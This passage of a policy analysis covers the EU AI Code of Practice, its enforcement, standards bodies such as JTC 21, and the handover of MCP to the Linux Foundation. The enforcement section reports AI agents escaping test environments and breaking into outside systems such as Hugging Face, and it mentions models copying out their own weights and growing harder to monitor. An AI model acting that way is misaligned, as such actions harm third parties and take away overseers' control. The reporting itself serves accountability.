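The European Commission gave the drafting to 13 experts in September 2024. They led four working groups with nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and academia, and took comments through plenary sessions, workshops and written feedback on successive drafts. The companies that would have to follow the code also had separate workshops with the drafters. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned participants that a suggestion the drafters had accepted might be dropped later, and that a passage they had left unchanged might be one they hadn't reached. A third draft followed in March 2025.

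Nine of the experts wrote the safety chapter. They include Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Marta Ziosi, co-author of the interview study on AI standards described earlier. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs call themselves "independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia, and policymaking". Their experience in industry is a kind of tie to it, at least a past one. But the Commission, rather than the labs, chose them, so they were more separate from the labs than a company is when it writes its own safety framework.

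### Risk thresholds

A company that signs the code must adopt a Safety and Security Framework. For each systemic risk it identifies, the company defines tiers of model capability and describes the safeguards needed at each tier. Anthropic's 2023 policy worked in much the same way. METR soon published an example framework for the code, following an earlier version based on the third draft (METR, 2025).

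The drafters tightened this design. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the current model can do. The company must estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far. It must also leave a safety margin for error, for instance because its tests may not have revealed everything the model can do, and justify to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. This justification would be hard for the companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues found vague about acceptable risk.

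The code differs most from California's SB 53 in what it requires when the risk is too high. A company may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. This requirement is close to the Seoul promise to stop, which SB 53 left out.

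However, the company still decides how much risk is acceptable. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the main benefit is that a company has to set its limits in advance, when it has less reason to fit them to a particular product. It can revise them later, but has to explain the change in a log and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The chapter does not require the office to approve the change first.

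The labs also keep some collective influence over what the code demands. Its glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available, so that standard could fall if every lab lowered its own. As a partial check, the drafters expect that companies will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

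### External evaluation

Unlike SB 53, the code makes independent outside evaluation the default. A company that releases a model without it must show the AI Office that it met one of two conditions for an exemption. A company that does use an outside evaluator must justify its choice by the evaluator's qualifications and hand over any available report, and the evaluator keeps control over publication.

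Evaluators also get access after release. A company must give an "adequate number" of them free use of its most capable version and of the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, they can see that too. The company may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who keep to certain conditions. It normally can't delay the release of their findings for more than 30 business days.

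These protections are unusually concrete, but the company selects the evaluators by criteria it writes itself and decides how many are enough. It can also refuse this access if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. Much depends on how strictly the AI Office applies the code's test for this, which is in an appendix.

The final text of the code requires companies to allocate responsibility for assurance. It presumes that they have done enough if they make a set of appointments that includes someone, such as a head of internal audit, who assures the board that the risk process is adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a table that compares the code with company frameworks, summarises the measure more strictly, as a duty to make that appointment. Even the looser provision would be new for the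 companies whose frameworks had nothing on internal audit.

### Incident reporting

The drafters left companies the least discretion over incident reporting. The deadlines start when a company becomes aware that its model was directly or indirectly involved in an incident, and they also apply if it has good reason to suspect this.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
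|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company then has to update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadlines for initial reports are all as short as California's general deadline or shorter, although California's rule for imminent danger to life is stricter than anything in the table. The European list also includes harms much less severe than those California defines as catastrophic, and it covers the "entire model lifecycle", which, according to another part of the chapter, includes development before a model goes on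 the market. That wording became important in 2026, when several models caused incidents during testing.

The code gives the regulator, the AI Office, more information than it gives the public. The office receives the unredacted framework and a detailed report on each new model, with cuts only where national security law requires them. Companies must publish summaries of both only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, though AI Frontiers writes that they must publish them. California requires publication outright. The code therefore suits people who trust the AI Office to read the documents for them.

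### Complaints from both sides

While the experts were still drafting the code, campaigners objected that the companies had too much access to them. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, published an investigation based on interviews and lobby papers. The groups concluded that tech companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the process and had weakened the rules for advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). In June they also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, alleging that consultancies hired by the Commission to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

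Similar complaints continued as the final text approached. At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access late in the process. Most of the thousand participants had already commented by then. If the companies could see or influence text that the others could not, the size of the consultation would be little evidence that it was fair.

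Companies, by contrast, complained that the code went too far. In a confidential lobby paper in early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a serious threat to AI innovation in the EU. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes the paper as evidence of the industry's campaign. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission objecting to the code.

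To test whether this pressure amounted to capture, the code can be compared with the AI Act, which already existed. Carpenter recommends this check, which was not possible for the labs' early policies. Meta's paper shows that at least one company intended to weaken the text, and the private meetings gave companies an opportunity to do so. It is harder to show that they moved the text away from the Act's purpose. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its changes from the second draft as streamlining, clarification and added detail. This does not refute the campaigners, because an edit that simplifies a rule may also remove a protection. But the final chapter kept duties that are burdensome for the labs, including the duty to hold back a model with unacceptable risks. If the companies did weaken the code, the result looks like weak capture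 in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because it is still better than no rule.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the final text, as EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* noted. xAI signed only part of it, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went further than the law. Meta's refusal suggests that the industry did not get everything it wanted, though a company may hold out for more even after winning concessions.

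Signing appeals to companies for a practical reason. The Act applies to them whether or not they sign, and the code gives them a method of complying that the regulator has already accepted. The European Commission (2025) tells providers that they can rely on the safety chapter to meet their duties for models with systemic risk. A company that does not sign has to work out its own method and persuade the AI Office that the method is good enough.

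The chairs partly answer the charge of overreach in their statement. They describe the chapter as a voluntary tool that specifies "a way of complying" with part of the Act, so a company that thinks it excessive can choose another way. That freedom may be narrow in practice. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the EU, writes that the AI Office now expects developers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If the office does measure everyone against the chapters, Meta has a point, since a company that refused the code would have to match it anyway.

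The campaigners complained that some participants had more access than others to the people who wrote the code. The Commission says on its website that independent experts wrote it in a process open to many interests. That would be a good answer to anyone who thought the labs wrote the code, but it doesn't address the complaint about unequal access.

### The Commission begins to enforce the Act

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler dates the requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency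 measures*.

In one set of requests, the Commission asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It did not name the recipients, but said they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set concerned copyright and training data, and went to companies that had neither published the required summaries of their data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported on September 2 that, by the Commission's count, it had written to more than 30 companies.

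Some developers seem to have avoided a letter from the Commission by cooperating with it. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests, and in September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, as Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She said both companies had filed incident reports,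 but the Commission still had no overall view. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

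On December 4, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the smallest company that California counts as a large developer, 3 per cent of sales would be about fifteen times the state's maximum penalty for a single violation.

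A case against either lab would have to settle whether the Act covers accidents during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (both views reported in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts also question how far those powers reach. According to Bloomberg's sources, one possible way around the research exemption is to treat the incidents as a failure of the company's internal risk assessment.

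The code's wording helps the Commission because signatories accepted duties that cover development as well as sale. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. If a court held that Article 55 does not cover testing, the Commission could hardly fine a company for breaking a promise that went further than the law.

Benifei also doubts that the AI Office has enough staff for the job. The New Indian Express reports that it employs about 125 people, while Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the total at 140, with 40 working on AI safety. The EU also had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders. The Commission has been able to demand access to models since August, but an EU official admitted that such a delay could happen again.

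So the regulator still depends on the labs for much of what it knows. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full range of powers, including fines and removing a model from the market.

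### Whether the chairs or the law made the difference

The companies probably accepted the code mainly because of the law. Even a company that doubted the chairs' neutrality would have gained from an approved way to meet duties it could not avoid. Meta faced the same chairs as the other companies, and it objected to the reach of the rules. The labs had also shown at Seoul that they would make similar promises in documents that no neutral party had written. They could drop those promises without consequence. A company that withdraws from the European code is still bound by Article 55 and has to satisfy it another way.

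The chairs may have mattered more to the Commission. It could present the text as the work of people with no model to sell, which would have been difficult if OpenAI or Google had drafted the same clauses. The chairs may also have made the code stricter. California had academic advisers too, yet its law lacks both the code's duty to hold back a dangerous model and its guaranteed access for outside evaluators. But the European experts were interpreting a law that already required companies to reduce systemic risk, while California's legislature was still deciding what to require, so the difference may be due more to the existing EU law than to who drafted the code.

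Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cared most about partiality, and the independent chairs did not satisfy them. They objected chiefly to unequal access, which fits the fair-process explanation better than the neutrality one. The Commission and the member states approved the code despite their complaint. The civil society groups behind the 2026 letter instead asked the EU to enforce the code in full, although much of it resembles what the labs had written for themselves. They also objected that nobody could yet check whether the labs were following it.

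## European and international standards bodies

The EU's code of practice covers general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure, the Commission uses an older method, asking Europe's standards organisations to write harmonised standards. No lab owns these organisations, and their procedures formally favour nobody. If authority depends on perceived neutrality, they should have a clear advantage over a lab that publishes its own safety framework.

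### How a draft becomes a standard

CEN and CENELEC are European organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. A standard goes through five stages:

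1. Experts in a working group write a draft by consensus, often starting from text that members have contributed.
2. The national bodies open the draft to a public enquiry. Anyone from a member country may comment, even without belonging to the national body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation publishes.
3. The working group goes through the comments and revises the draft.
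4. The national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify the result.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Before a vote, each national body consults a "mirror committee" of its members and agrees on a position. The head of the national delegation must present that position rather than a personal view. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), Microsoft employees regularly head at least three delegations. The rules allow this because they restrict what delegates may do, not whom they work for. In a standards body, "neutral" therefore means roughly that everyone follows the same procedure, even if they have an interest in the outcome.

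The international counterpart of JTC 21 is SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC, which give each country one vote. Under its formal scope, which iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* reproduces, JTC 21 must consider adopting SC 42's standards. Agreements between the European and international organisations also give priority to international work if it meets European legal requirements. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. SC 42's influence extends beyond Europe because world trade rules encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, as Roberts and Ziosi explain.

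### The legal force of a private document

Following a harmonised standard gives a company a presumption of conformity, but only once the Commission has published the standard's reference, and only for the requirements the standard covers. As with the code of practice, a company may comply in another way. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own systems, so a weak standard could let a weak system onto the market without outside examination.

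If the standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the European Commission write its own "common specifications" instead. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient.

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice limit how far the European Commission can leave the writing of harmonised standards to private standards bodies. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that the Commission must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and confirm that the final drafts comply with the law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law although private organisations write them. It also found an overriding public interest in letting people read the standards at issue. This was a problem for CEN and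 CENELEC because their national members sell standards.

The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry that September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she found the Commission's statement hard to reconcile with the rulings. The Commission then accepted that it must monitor the process and assess the results, but maintained that it may not interfere in the technical drafting. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers.

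The rulings give the public a right to the finished text, but it is less clear whether they also give a right to know who argued for it. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not law until the Official Journal cites the standard, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. Anjinho replied in April 2026, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. On November 27 she asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

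### Who can afford to take part

Equal rules most benefit those with the time and money to use them. A company can join the national body of every European country where it has a branch, pay the fee in each and seek a place on each mirror committee. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described the same practice at ISO. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands to support similar views and turned out to have the same line manager. They could count as seven voices in favour under the committee's rules.

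Civil society groups have more trouble taking part. Someone from a non-profit said it took nine months to get access to the documents. Experts usually pay for their own travel. National committees may have dozens of members, but an officer of one estimated that about twenty people keep up with the work and at most five write the standards. The British mirror committee listed 89 people, two of them from civil society.

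The EU tries to compensate by funding four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. The consumer organisation ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, for all their standards work. The Commission says this mostly covers their costs. The organisations can take part in the drafting but have no vote.

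These organisations have still gained some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, provides the convenor of the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Corporate Europe Observatory itself stresses that convenors have a lot of power because they decide when a group has reached consensus. It made this point about SC 42, where employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led working groups, but the same should be true of JTC 21.

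### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore compiled its own list of 143 people. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others had described as members, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar material.

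| Employer | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others (the remainder) | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55 per cent combines corporations and consultancies. The group found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. It named nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, though most of those companies had only one member.

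The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm the membership of everyone on it. The Commission had told it that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts, while *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives more than 300. If the number was 200, the combined share of corporations and consultancies could have been anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent, depending on who the 57 missing members were. The group saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention the committee online, but a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise membership than a civil servant does.

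Others have repeated the figure without these limits. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, described the 143 as the members taking part in the committee. The abstract of *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper, applies "over half" to the whole committee.

Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, agreed that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry made up the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society had more experts on the committee than in the standards work for other safety laws.

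A year later the Commission cited a questionnaire from JTC 21's inclusiveness group, which the trade union confederation leads. By that measure, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This seems to contradict the campaigners' count, but the two may differ mainly in how they categorised people. In the campaigners' sample, 62 per cent of people did not work directly for a corporation. If the questionnaire treated many consultants as independents, both majorities could be real. Outsiders can't check this because the results are on an internal platform.

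The Commission, which decides whether a standard may have legal force, also can't easily check whose employees wrote it. It told the Ombudsman that the membership list available to it shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best evidence of how a committee's membership affects a standard comes from a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 wrote and ISO and IEC published in 2023. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to an expert who sat on both committees, American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use 42001 to meet this requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at SC 42 and was also editing the corresponding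 work at JTC 21.

Other experts objected that the standard did not fit the law. It deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. It also uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, whereas the Act means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, if a hiring tool discriminates against some applicants, a company using ISO's definition could weigh the harm to them against its own opportunities and profits. Under the Act's definition, the company has to protect the applicants' rights.

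The committee eventually agreed to go through 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from the rest. The argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year. The European Commission separately assessed 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement.

The expert who had sat on both committees said that nobody at SC 42 had challenged the definition of risk until it came up at JTC 21 in connection with a law. A consensus procedure takes account only of objections from those present, and insiders said that SC 42 was made up almost entirely of people from large technology companies. The definition may not have been meant to weaken protection, since organisational risk is a natural subject for a management standard. But a committee with more people from consumer groups or unions would probably have noticed earlier that the definition left out the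 people AI might harm.

The companies did not get what they wanted in this dispute, which counts against the strongest claims of capture. Their opponents could argue from the fixed text of the law, and the Commission could refuse to cite a standard that departed from it. Neither safeguard existed when SC 42 wrote the original standard.

### More than three years for the first standard

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. That February, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. By early 2026, the Commission had told the Ombudsman that it was worried about the delay and that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to act.

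JTC 21 had by then adopted a new timetable. ETUC reported in December 2025 that members saw it at a plenary meeting in Copenhagen, and that it set strict time limits on resolving comments. The limits could speed up the work considerably, but a group with a fixed number of days may give difficult comments less attention. That could weaken the public enquiry, which is the main chance for people outside the working groups to change a draft.

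EU legislators then postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legislators cited the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards still aren't ready.

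Some effects of the delay will outlast those dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in mid-2027 might therefore never have to meet the requirements for that version.

On October 19, 2026, the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard under the Act, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. The standard covers quality management, the subject of the dispute over 42001. A company that follows it is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), but not with the Act's other requirements.

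The standard took about 41 months from the Commission's original request, while the code of practice took about ten from the start of drafting. The comparison is a little unfair to JTC 21, because the code did not need the consent of national delegations and gives companies less legal protection. Still, frontier labs released several generations of models in those 41 months.

### What frameworks and standards each lack

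These standards differ from the labs' own documents in more than speed. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance institute, compares company safety frameworks with international risk management standards. The frameworks' strength is their detail about frontier AI, such as capability thresholds and the test results that trigger further action.

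But the frameworks often leave out the reasoning that connects these parts. Many don't define risk, explain why a threshold is set where it is, or show what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. If a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can help a novice with a certain laboratory task, an outsider can check whether the model has reached that threshold but, without the reasoning, can't check whether the threshold is in the right place.

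International standards are strong where the frameworks are weak, in their procedures for identifying risks systematically, justifying criteria, linking assessments to those risks and checking whether the whole system works. High-stakes industries have used and refined these procedures for decades. However, the standards are often abstract, were not written with frontier AI in mind, and are updated too slowly for the technology. A company could follow one carefully and still not learn which biological or cyber capabilities to test for.

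Ziosi and colleagues recommend putting the frameworks' specific measures inside the standards' more rigorous structure. The code of practice, which Ziosi helped to draft, already does something similar. Standards bodies would then rely on the labs for much of the technical content, since the labs have the most experience with the tests. They would have to apply neutral procedures to material from interested parties, as happened with ISO/IEC 42001.

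### Whether fair procedure is enough

The Commission has continued to rely on JTC 21 despite the delays and complaints about its membership, more for its expertise than for its neutrality. Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude AI providers and the technical knowledge the work needs.

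The Commission has been stricter about partiality where it had an alternative. It left ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, out of its request, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had gained too much influence there. It had used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess earlier harmonised standards, but it had its own staff assess the AI standards. Ernst & Young has clients in the industry and people on JTC 21, although the Commission said it made the change because it had enough expertise in-house. These choices fit the prediction that officials will tolerate partiality until somebody similarly competent can do the job.

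Companies have been slower to rely on the standards bodies. According to Roberts and Ziosi, few adopt international AI standards voluntarily, despite the strong reputation of the bodies that write them. ISO/IEC 42001 is an exception, and they cite Anthropic as a user. A good reputation evidently isn't enough when following a standard costs money and brings no legal benefit. EN 18286 does bring a legal benefit, but companies don't have to comply with Article 17 until December 2027.

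## Giving a lab's technical standard to a neutral foundation

Companies have been slow to adopt AI standards from bodies with neutral procedures, but they quickly adopted one that a single lab wrote and controlled. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a set of technical rules that lets AI models use outside tools and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and within six months its largest rivals had announced that they would support it. Anthropic did not give it to a neutral foundation until December 2025. The rivals' earlier support suggests that a lab's authority does not always depend on being seen as neutral.

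### Rivals adopted MCP while Anthropic controlled it

MCP saves programmers a lot of repeated work. Before it, as Anthropic explained at the launch, developers had to write a custom connection for every new data source. Connecting each of 10 AI applications separately to each of 100 data sources would take 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application needs one client and each source needs one server, for a total of 10 + 100 = 110 pieces of software. A company that adopts the protocol can immediately use every server that others have built.

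Block, a payments company, and Apollo had integrated MCP by its launch, and several makers of programming tools were working on it. OpenAI followed on March 26, 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "people love MCP" in a post reproduced in Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK*. The move was notable partly because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded startup rival, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025).

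AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promoted MCP in a series of posts on April 1. AWSInsider (2025) quotes its practical reasons, which were that developers could connect to any system in the same way and that an AI agent could gain new abilities without changes to the application's code. By April 10 Google had also decided to adopt MCP, and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis pointed to its rapid emergence as an open standard (Tech Newsday's *Google Adopts Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol* (2025)).

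On May 19, Microsoft (2025) announced broad support for MCP as part of its work on "open standards and shared infrastructure". Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub joined the protocol's steering committee the same day, according to The Star's *GitHub, Microsoft join Anthropic's MCP steering committee* (2025). AWS joined too, and said in *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 1* that it would also support Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents, so that developers would not be tied to one standard.

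These companies cited usefulness, popularity and openness, but none said it trusted Anthropic to be neutral. Openness offers some protection against a biased owner, because anyone can use and change the open-source code, and outsiders had a growing part in writing it. AWS engineers contributed a feature to the June 2025 version that lets a server ask the user for missing information. In July the project's maintainers introduced a formal procedure for anyone to propose changes (Model Context Protocol (2025)).

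GitHub later named openness as a core reason for MCP's growth. This fits the explanation that people accept a rule because the process behind it is fair. But OpenAI, AWS and Google had all committed to MCP before the formal procedure existed, so a useful protocol with open code was apparently enough for them.

### What the transfer changed

On December 9, 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts widely used open-source software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), MCP by then had more than 10,000 active public servers, and developers were downloading its software kits over 97 million times a month.

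Some adopters now began to talk about neutrality. AWS said in *Shaping the future of MCP* that developers could build "with the knowledge that no single company will dictate its future direction". OpenAI (2025) said the foundation would provide "neutral stewardship" as agents came into real-world use. Google was less concerned about ownership. A day after the transfer, its *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services* (Bachman and Berenberg, 2025) still called MCP "Anthropic's" protocol and emphasised that it had become a common standard.

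AWS and OpenAI were backing the foundation and had reason to praise it, so their statements are weak evidence of what they had wanted from Anthropic. AWS's point is still plausible, because a company that has built products on a protocol has much more to lose if the owner changes the terms than one that is only trying it out and can drop it. Neutral ownership may do more to keep adopters than to attract them.

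Google's Agent2Agent protocol offers a little more support for the neutrality claim. Google gave it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and Lin and Hsiao's *Google transfers AI communication protocol A2A to Linux Foundation, AWS joins support* reports that AWS announced its backing at the time of the transfer. But Microsoft had already adopted Agent2Agent by then, and AWS had adopted MCP without waiting for a transfer. AWS may have wanted more reassurance from Google because the two compete for cloud customers.

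The legal changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) were real but limited. According to its published governance rules, MCP is now part of LF Projects, LLC, whose policies cover the use of MCP's trademarks. Contributors keep the copyright in new work, so the foundation does not own all the code. They release that work under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and alter it. LF Projects must also approve any change to the project's governance rules, so Anthropic cannot simply take back control.

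The foundation's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists what companies pay for a say in these decisions:

| Membership | Fee for existing Linux Foundation members | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | A board seat and full votes on key governance and policy decisions |
| Gold | $200,000 | The right to nominate a candidate for a shared board seat |
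| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | Participation in working groups and the right to nominate people for committees |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | Participation without a vote |

The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho, a member of a web standards mailing list, wrote that this "looks like a pay for access model". Joshua Cornejo replied with links to the fees of two other standards and software organisations, and said the money mostly pays for their staff (Cornejo, 2025, in *Agentic AI Foundation*). Both have a point. The largest payers get the most influence over the foundation's money and priorities, but no fee buys a vote on the text of MCP. The fees have not deterred many organisations, since the foundation had 247 members by August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New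 Members* (2026).

### What stayed with Anthropic's engineers

When the project announced the transfer, it told users that "for MCP little changes" (Model Context Protocol (2025)). The same maintainers continued to decide what the protocol should contain. The two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers below them. One of them, David Soria Parra, created MCP at Anthropic with a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers. The other, Den Delimarsky, an Anthropic employee who had previously worked at Microsoft, became a lead maintainer in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol (2026)).

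The rules give these positions to individuals rather than companies, and no company has a reserved seat. Employees of Anthropic's rivals do take part in decisions. Engineers from Microsoft, Google and Anthropic became core maintainers in January 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026). An AWS engineer joined them in April, and OpenAI's Nick Cooper is also a core maintainer. The core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. But a lead maintainer who works for Anthropic can overrule them all, although the project expects lead maintainers to explain their reasons publicly.

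The other core maintainers would find it hard to remove this veto. Only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment to the governance rules, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must then vote for it. There are eight core maintainers, including the two lead maintainers, so an amendment needs six votes, at least four of them from the others. The lead maintainers could also replace colleagues who opposed them. The main formal check from outside is that LF Projects must approve any amendment.

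Anthropic's continued influence does not seem to have deterred companies from using MCP. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. That is about five times the December figure, though the two counts may not cover the same kits. The transfer may have contributed to this growth, but use was already growing quickly before it. Adopters seem to have been content with neutral ownership and a share in the work, even though people from Anthropic kept the final say.

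### Appia

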